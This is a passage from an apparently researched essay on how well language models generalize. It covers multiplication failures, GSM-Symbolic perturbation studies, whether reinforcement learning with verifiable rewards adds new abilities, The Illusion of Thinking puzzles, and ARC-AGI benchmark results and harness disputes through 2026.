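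Two changes to the training each fixed this. In one, Bai and colleagues started with problems that showed every step, then removed a few more steps in each round until only the question and answer remained. The two-layer network then got 100% right without writing out any steps. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the ones it needed. In the other, they left out the written steps from the start and trained the network to predict the running total behind each digit as well as the answer. It reached 99%.

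A two-layer transformer can therefore use the method, but ordinary training doesn't find it. The cause is again the training, though not the order of the facts this time. The adjustments that at first reduce errors lead the network to a solution that can't compute the middle digits, and no small further adjustment improves it. Bai and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not help, but they also cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy, so the failure isn't total at every scale.

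*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this diagnosis. Each step of multiplication on paper involves only two digits and a carry, so the task itself doesn't require connecting distant digits. That need arises because the network receives the problem as a single line of digits. Five architectures, including the transformer and a rival called Mamba, failed with this layout. If the layout is the cause, a different one might make the task easy, and transformers have no special weakness at multiplication.

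These repairs were specific to multiplication. Bai and colleagues had to know which running total the network needed, and nobody can supply such a hint for a problem whose solution is unknown. Their work offers some support for doubts about premise 2, that falling loss brings general ability, because it shows that ordinary training can miss a simple rule that the network could represent. The weakness hardly matters for arithmetic itself, because a model can use a calculator. Bai and colleagues note that recent commercial models may multiply correctly by doing so.

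### Changing the names and numbers

Researchers have also altered questions that models could already answer. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. In another test, they added a clause meant to be irrelevant, such as a remark that some of the fruit was unusually small. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the largest drop was about 65 points. They concluded that language models do not perform formal reasoning.

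The results for new names and numbers are weaker than this conclusion suggests. Llama 3 8B got 74% of the original problems right, but with only 100 questions, that score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 65% and 82%. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* pointed out in November 2024 that the model's scores on the altered sets were within that range, from about 69% to 81%. The new numbers were also larger. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template used between 100 and 500. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, the harder arithmetic in that template alone would have reduced accuracy by about 4.5 points, compared with a total drop of 5.9 points on the benchmark.

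Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the original open models. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. In four of those eight, the change was no longer significant after they allowed for the larger numbers. The remaining weaknesses varied:

- Phi-2 no longer showed a significant drop when it could write a computer program to do the arithmetic.
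- Gemma-2b no longer showed one when it first listed the quantities in the problem.
- Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B seemed to rely on patterns from their training data, since no other explanation fitted.

With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily have gone undetected in the other 12 models. Still, reliance on memorized wording best explained the results of only two of the 20 models. All 20 were small and from 2024 or earlier.

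The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which chance can't explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that many of the clauses were ambiguous. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released its questions, so the post used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the added clauses as truly irrelevant. These included a statement that a worker had taken unpaid leave in an earlier month, but not one that reviewers had reclassified some of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers.

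On the full set, the drop was about as large as in the original study. On the 117 accepted questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points in March 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. GPT-4o was the version that was current in 2024, so progress in AI can't explain the difference. It is reasonable for a model to guess that a number in a question matters, because people rarely mention numbers that don't.

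This is a serious objection to the original conclusion, but an AI model chose the clauses and may have kept those that models find easiest to ignore. A second AI judge accepted 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops were just as small on its selection. Giving the same questions to people would be a better test. If people also subtracted the reclassified baskets, the drop would not be evidence about machine reasoning.

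### Better performance on likely answers

One failure does seem to come directly from training on next-token prediction. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argued that to understand a model, one should ask what problem its training made it solve. An autoregressive model, which is trained to predict each token from the ones before it, should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

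They tested this with tasks such as shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The decoding rule works equally well on a common sentence and a string of unlikely words, but models were more accurate when the decoded text was likely. The same was true when the models translated text into Pig Latin, swapped articles in a sentence or reversed a list of words.

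OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model trained to write out its working, still showed the pattern, though more weakly. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tests but was still more accurate on likely answers in all four tasks.

This pattern doesn't imply that models store the answers. A decoder that mostly applies the rule, and uses the probabilities of English text to resolve doubtful letters, would produce the same pattern. McCoy and colleagues said their approach makes some successes more impressive, since it is remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode such a cipher at all. In practice, a model may replace a surprising correct answer with a familiar wrong one, which is especially bad in research, where the surprising answers are often the valuable ones.

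### How people compare

People show weaker versions of several of these failures. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forward than backward. Berglund and colleagues cite psychological studies in which backward recall was harder, but they know of no human case as extreme as GPT-3's score of zero. Someone who has just read that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can say who composed it, but the fairest comparison for that reader may be a model with the sentence in its prompt, which also succeeds. A better human comparison for facts stored in a model's parameters would be something a person learned months ago and has recalled in only one direction.

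In Patel's debate, the Believer answers the Tom Cruise example by saying that chimpanzees must have far more embarrassing weaknesses, and that these didn't stop a similar brain, three times larger and somewhat adjusted, from becoming human. This reply is half right, because greater size didn't improve GPT-3's results in the reversal test, but modest changes in training helped other models a great deal.

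Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but that doesn't mean they don't understand multiplication. A model that fails only when it has to answer at once has a similar limitation. A careful person can reliably do the multiplication on paper, so a model that still fails when it writes out its steps is worse than that person at following a procedure. In 2023, GPT-4 failed on large problems even when it wrote out its steps.

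That limitation is also shrinking. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and that time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Three minutes is still very short for scientific work, but scientists write out their reasoning for such work, and models can too.

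## Whether reasoning training adds ability or only draws it out

The Skeptic in Patel's debate objected that nobody had shown reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities rather than bringing out ones it already has. The objection matters more now than in 2023, because much recent progress has come from this kind of training. If a reasoning model only does more reliably what its pretrained version could already do, the limits of learning from web text still apply to it.

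### Learning from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from a base model, usually one that has only been pretrained. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several attempts, each with its working. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the attempt is code. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, regardless of the working.

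GRPO, the algorithm in most of the studies below, then gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the incorrect attempts less probable. If all eight attempts are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

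As Millidge pointed out, this method can reward a correct answer that people rarely write. The model also writes its own training material, so it isn't limited by the stock of human text. But training can't reward a solution that the model never writes, so it might only make the model's lucky successes more frequent.

### One attempt or 256

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

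pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Imagine a base model that has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is 30 times as good on the first attempt, but the base model solves more problems when each gets 46 or more attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same crossover in real models with up to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The next table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved during training. The new problems came from the same collection as the practice problems.

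| Training steps | Practice, 1 attempt | Practice, 256 attempts | New, 1 attempt | New, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

First-attempt accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. After training step 150, the model improved mostly on the practice problems, which suggests that it was partly memorizing them. In another test, on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four more. In programming, the overlap was nearly complete, but one trained model solved a problem that its base model had missed.

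Yue and colleagues concluded that current reasoning training makes a model find correct solutions more efficiently but leaves it within the limits of its base model. They contrast this with Go, where programs trained from scratch by reinforcement learning became better than any human. There are far more possible texts than Go moves, so a language model exploring at random would almost never find a reward. Pretraining makes the search feasible by steering the model toward sensible attempts, but it also steers the model away from unusual ones. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did extend what a model could solve, because it introduced methods from outside the base model.

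### Why rare solutions disappear

A falling pass@256 means that training removed some abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a correct one only about 8% of the time. Training can therefore settle on a wrong approach before the model earns a reward for the right one.

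The total that Yue and colleagues measured can fall even when a model is learning to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems that the model already solved frequently could lower pass@256.

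Another reply is that the earlier experiments stopped training too early. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that the 2025 paper *ProRL* argued that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. More steps don't achieve this by themselves, since Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 kept falling as training continued. The ProRL team also suspected that earlier experiments were too narrow, because they often used only one subject, such as mathematics.

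Results differ from model to model. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that training raised first-attempt accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the knowledge was already there, and it probably was for most of the problems. But the rise in pass@256 is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Simple probes of the model's internal activity support Bangera and Gupta's view more directly, since the probes detected reasoning mistakes about equally well at every stage of training.

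### Counting lucky guesses

Pass@k also counts an answer as correct even when the working is nonsense. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once. A large k may therefore overstate the ability of a base model that produces many different bad solutions.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B beat its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks, training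 made less difference because the base model soon found correct solutions too. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement; it had been trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning behind it. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. Attempts with correct reasoning then earn above-average rewards, so training makes correct reasoning more common. Training will also reinforce a flawed method if it happens to give right answers. Many of the trained model's correct answers to easy practice questions still came with flawed reasoning.

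Lucky guesses probably don't account for the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and five of six AIME problems. They also saw the crossover in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. However, the hand check covered few problems, and Wen and colleagues relied on an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the working. It is still uncertain how much guessing inflates the base models' scores on hard mathematics.

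### Building new procedures from old parts

Base models are trained on so much web text that nobody can be sure one lacked a given ability. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by creating their own pretraining data. They trained a small model on a game with strings of letters, in which each rule replaces a short string with a single letter or does the reverse. The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter, writing down every step within a limit of 256 tokens. Solving the harder problems with ordinary steps would have exceeded that limit.

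On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It did so by merging steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". The researchers could check every step against the rules, and few of the trained model's steps were invalid. A model that only imitated its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then stopped improving, and it picked up many invalid steps from attempts that happened to succeed.

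Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-4B, a model pretrained on ordinary data, to simplify logical circuits. Given 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the version before reinforcement learning rarely solved any within 1,024. In seven of nine test circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a simplification that its training had never demonstrated or required.

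This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce procedures that the base model almost never uses. However, the hard problems were hard only because of the token limit, and with more tokens the base model might have solved them by ordinary steps. The shortcuts also depended on pretraining, since the model never reliably developed them when its pretraining data rarely showed several reductions in a row.

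Other experiments test whether a model that has learned separate skills will combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual functions that transform strings, then trained it on combinations of them with reinforcement learning. The model could then handle new combinations, including longer ones than it had practiced. This ability carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the individual skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

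He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, show that the results of training depend heavily on what the model practices. Their models practiced operations on lists and similar data structures, such as inserting or deleting an item. Practice on single operations barely improved performance on sequences that mixed them, whereas practice on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. *Composition-RL* (2026) found that practice on two-part mathematics problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. Similarly, in the fine-tuning experiment with Skill-Mix, training on texts that each showed one skill hardly helped a model combine skills.

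*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues. Its models practiced problems with three to five parts, but they improved only if earlier training had included some two-part examples, possibly because a model with no experience of combining steps almost never solves such problems and so earns no rewards to learn from. If so, reinforcement learning can extend an ability only if the model already has it in a weak form.

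### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, is the best-known case against reasoning models. It used puzzles because they can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is present.

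Shojaee and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning versions did better, even when the ordinary versions could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. On hard puzzles, both scored zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed completely, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

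Critics made two main objections. The first is that the test measured how much a model could write. A full list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks has 32,767 entries, which at more than two tokens per move would not fit in the 64,000 tokens that Shojaee and colleagues allowed. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle, and nearly all the programs were correct. The second objection, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also makes, is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three.

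Both objections are correct about the hardest puzzles, but the models began to fail on much easier ones. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes only 255 moves, which easily fit within the limit. Claude also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and a model could recall the solution.

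A better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi is that the models knew the method but made mistakes carrying it out. A model that gets 99% of moves right will complete 255 moves without an error only 8% of the time. This would also explain why giving the models the algorithm didn't help. The river crossing fits the deflationary readings better. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of it are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, the models were limited by their unfamiliarity with the puzzle, since an 11-move solution gives errors little chance to accumulate.

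### Written reasoning outside the training distribution

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the interpolation reading more strictly by training models from scratch, so that they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The tasks used two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to write out each step before giving the answer.

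The models got everything right on combinations they had practiced. When the researchers withheld one of the four possible two-step combinations from training, accuracy on it was 0.01%, even though the models had practiced both operations. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to produce four. The results were similar for models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B followed the same trends after fine-tuning on these tasks.

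Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on a model's average error in a new setting. Leaving out a small term for sampling error, it is

error on the test ≤ error in training + 2 × B × Δ

B is the largest possible error on a single case, and Δ measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The formula guarantees good performance when Δ is small, but it does not predict failure when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least B, which the error can never exceed. A withheld combination never occurs in training, so Δ is 1, and the theorem puts no useful limit on the error in the cases where the models failed. The case for the interpolation reading therefore depends on the experiments.

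Those experiments probably exaggerate the weakness of frontier models. Training on two operations and three combinations does little to teach a model that operations can be combined freely, whereas frontier models are trained on a great many operations and combinations. Zhao and colleagues also taught their models by imitation, without reinforcement learning. A comparison of the two methods by He and colleagues found that imitation worked well on problems of familiar length but much worse on longer ones, where reinforcement learning held up better. The failure that Zhao and colleagues found was also easy to repair, as models quickly learned a missing combination even when it made up only about one in 6,700 of the fine-tuning examples. If frontier models have similar gaps, developers could fill many of them with little extra data, provided they know where the gaps are.

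Reinforcement learning does not remove the problem, however. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to read a function's code and find inputs that produce a given output. It reached about 90% accuracy on functions it had not practiced, and still scored above 80% when the task required more solutions than in training. But it scored only 6% on functions that changed the length of a string, which none of the practice functions did.

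The model had learned to work backward through the function, and it did so in 85% of its attempts at familiar kinds of problems. On harder, unfamiliar kinds, it did so in less than half of its attempts and otherwise guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of tokens. So it had a method that worked but often didn't use it when the problem looked different. Adding practice problems with only one solution, where working backward is more certain to succeed, nearly doubled its use of the method on unfamiliar problems and greatly improved its accuracy. This was surprising because the added problems were less like the test than the original ones.

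Training a model to write out its reasoning can also help it in a new setting. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation, then tested them on a simulated shopping website. Agents that reasoned in writing before each action succeeded on 30.5% of the shopping tasks, compared with 1.0% for agents trained to act immediately. On the household tasks, the agents that acted immediately sometimes did slightly better, so testing only on familiar tasks would not have revealed the advantage.

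### The consequences for premise 2

Making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can amount to giving it a new ability, so the line between adding ability and drawing it out is blurry. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues this for long chains of reasoning, where small errors accumulate. If training raises a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.003% to 37%. Before training, the model could already do every step, but its chance of solving the whole problem at least once in 256 attempts was less than 1%.

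Even when one of a base model's 256 attempts is correct, someone has to identify which one. A computer can do this in programming and much of mathematics. In most other work, checking an answer is slow or expensive, so a model that is right 60% of the time is far more useful than one that is right 2% of the time. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about where the ability came from, but little evidence of how capable a model will be in use.

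Premise 2 is that falling loss brings general ability, including on unfamiliar tasks. Reasoning training weakens the link between loss and ability, since much of the recent gain came from a stage that the scaling formulas don't cover. Pretraining still matters because it supplies the steps that reinforcement learning combines and makes more reliable. But we can't predict from the pretraining loss curve how much reinforcement learning will improve models.

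On unfamiliar tasks, the controlled studies support a modest version of the premise. Models can learn to combine skills in new ways and to solve longer problems than they practiced, so they do more than memorize. But this usually requires practice at combining skills, and performance can collapse when a problem differs in a way that never varied in training. All of these studies used models with at most about 30 billion parameters and narrow training. Frontier models train on a much wider range of tasks, and the improvement of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles is one sign that this kind of training can help with novel problems.

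If generality depends on varied practice, developers have to create that variety, and automatic checking is easiest in mathematics and programming. The lack of improvement on Minerva suggests that training in one subject may not be enough for another. Premise 2 therefore remains plausible for fields where developers can generate and check many kinds of problems, but it is much less certain elsewhere. Premise 3 then depends partly on the cost of building training tasks, as well as the cost of computing power.

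## ARC-AGI: testing how efficiently a system acquires new skills

The experiments on reasoning training mostly involved small models and narrow tasks, so they are weak evidence about how the best models handle unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks designed to test this. François Chollet created the first version in 2019 from puzzles that people can solve without preparation, and he tried to design them so that neither memorized answers nor heavy practice would help. Language models did very badly on it for five years. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score on the third version, though people disagree about how much of that score is due to the model itself.

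### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet introduced the benchmark in a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. It defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how little experience a system needs to master a new task, given what it already knows. In simplified form, a system's efficiency on one task is

difficulty of generalization / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is an average of this over many tasks. The top of the fraction is large when the test cases differ a lot from the practice cases. Prior knowledge is whatever the system contained about the task at the start, and experience is the information it took in while practicing. Chollet defines all of these using the lengths of shortest programs, which no computer can calculate in general, so the formula is mainly a guide to designing tests.

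The definition divides by prior knowledge and experience because either can produce skill without intelligence. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. If the rules changed, the first program would probably adapt within an evening, while the second might need millions more games. A programmer could also write a winning strategy directly into a program, which would then play well without practice but fail under the new rules. A high score on a fixed task is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will do on the next one. But skill that comes from data or programming can still be useful or harmful, and the definition does not measure how much.

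### A grid puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of colored-grid puzzles like those CompressARC solved. Suppose that in one puzzle, the three example inputs show green lines on a black background, and the outputs are the same except that some black cells have turned yellow. In one pair, a green square has a yellow interior, which suggests a rule about squares. Another pair contains a lopsided loop that is also yellow inside, so the shape doesn't matter. In the last pair, the loop has a gap and nothing turns yellow. The simplest rule that fits all three is to fill whatever the green lines completely enclose. The solver must apply this rule to a larger grid with several tangled loops and get every cell right.

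A puzzle like this gives the solver very little experience, just three examples, and the only prior knowledge it requires is what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that a closed line has an inside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so the answer to one doesn't help with another. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles harder, often by requiring several rules in sequence. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, people take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

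### Results on the grid puzzles

The program that won the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. Much of its skill therefore came from the people who had chosen the operations. Language models did worse, with scores rising only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced.

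Pretraining grew enormously in those four years and loss fell, but scores on these puzzles barely improved. This is some of the best evidence against a simple version of premise 2, which holds that falling loss is enough to produce ability on unfamiliar tasks. According to the foundation's paper, the latest models in March 2026 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first.

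Scores rose once systems could adapt to each puzzle. Test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using the puzzle's own examples, reached 53.5% in the 2024 contest. In December of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet described this as a kind of adaptation that no earlier GPT model had shown. However, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not determine how much the training had helped.

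Systems reached high scores sooner on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, which won the 2025 contest with 24%, used a model with 4 billion parameters and cost about $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial systems scored higher at greater cost. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% at $30 per puzzle for a system the startup Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. By late December, Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles for less than $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-5.6 at 92.5%.

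The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private puzzles and that four teams passed the 85% target. Contest systems run offline under tight computing limits. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, a small fraction of what Poetiq's system cost a year earlier. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, got 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. CompressARC and AlexNot had scored much lower. On this task, then, high ability became cheap very soon after it first appeared, as premise 3 requires, although the cheap systems were built specifically for these puzzles.

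### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, requires the solver to find the evidence it needs, whereas a grid puzzle includes all of it at the start. The benchmark consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colors. At each turn the player can press one of a few keys, select a cell or undo a move, and nothing happens between turns. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win, so it has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing.

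ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one of the games, tu93, a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only colored cells. If pressing a key moves one block, that block is probably the player's, and whatever stops it is probably a wall. Knowing this may be enough to get around the maze, but the player also has to learn what happens when they meet a guard and where the patrols will be a few turns later.

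In one test, Astra could write and run its own computer programs while it played tu93. It first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one for the combat rules and another to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game to detect mistakes in its account of the rules.

The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. To make lucky wins rare, the designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

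### Counting actions against a human baseline

The scoring rewards players for learning a game quickly. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (human baseline / model's actions)^2

where the human baseline is also a number of actions. A model that takes 20 actions when the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Squaring the ratio means that a model gets little credit for winning by trying everything. In practice, tests of commercial models stop at five times the human number of actions, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline.

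Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, for a total of 15. Imagine that the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a model completes level 1 in 10 actions, takes 20 on each of levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15 = 15%

The score for the benchmark is the average over all the games.

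Actions stand in for experience in Chollet's formula, but only for experience of the game itself. The formula doesn't count reasoning between moves or anything a model learned before the test, including from far more text than any person could read. The designers therefore tried to keep prior knowledge from helping. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each is supposed to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could play both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

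The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, who played at a test center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, though a typical person can't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48%.

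### From below 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of four leading models. Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that gives a model memory and a way to act, and 99.9% with a harness designed for OpenAI's models.

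The number of actions is more informative than the score. With a harness like OpenAI's, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when the systems won. Instead, it found that models tended either to fail or to work out the rules and then play about as efficiently as a person.

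Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. For each game, it invented a shorthand for the positions of the objects, the effects of the controls and the moves still to come. In one game with mechanisms of adjustable length, a plan might list which ones to extend or retract, in order. These notes resemble the short descriptions the compression theorists have in mind, because a few lines replace thousands of colored cells and predict what will happen next.

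These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of Chollet's view, in which a model can handle only cases very close to its training examples. The foundation had designed the private games to be unlike anything public, and it chose the measure of efficiency before the models succeeded. The strict view could still be right if Astra's harness, rather than the model, was responsible for the results, or if OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

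### Whether the harness deserves the credit

OpenAI questioned the harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each turn the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and its brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much.

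The foundation had good reason to keep its harness simple, because people who know the games can build their understanding into the software, and the score then partly measures their understanding. In an early experiment, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and the foundation tested them on the others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. Its example is more mixed, since neither game was among the original three and the harness helped greatly with one of them.

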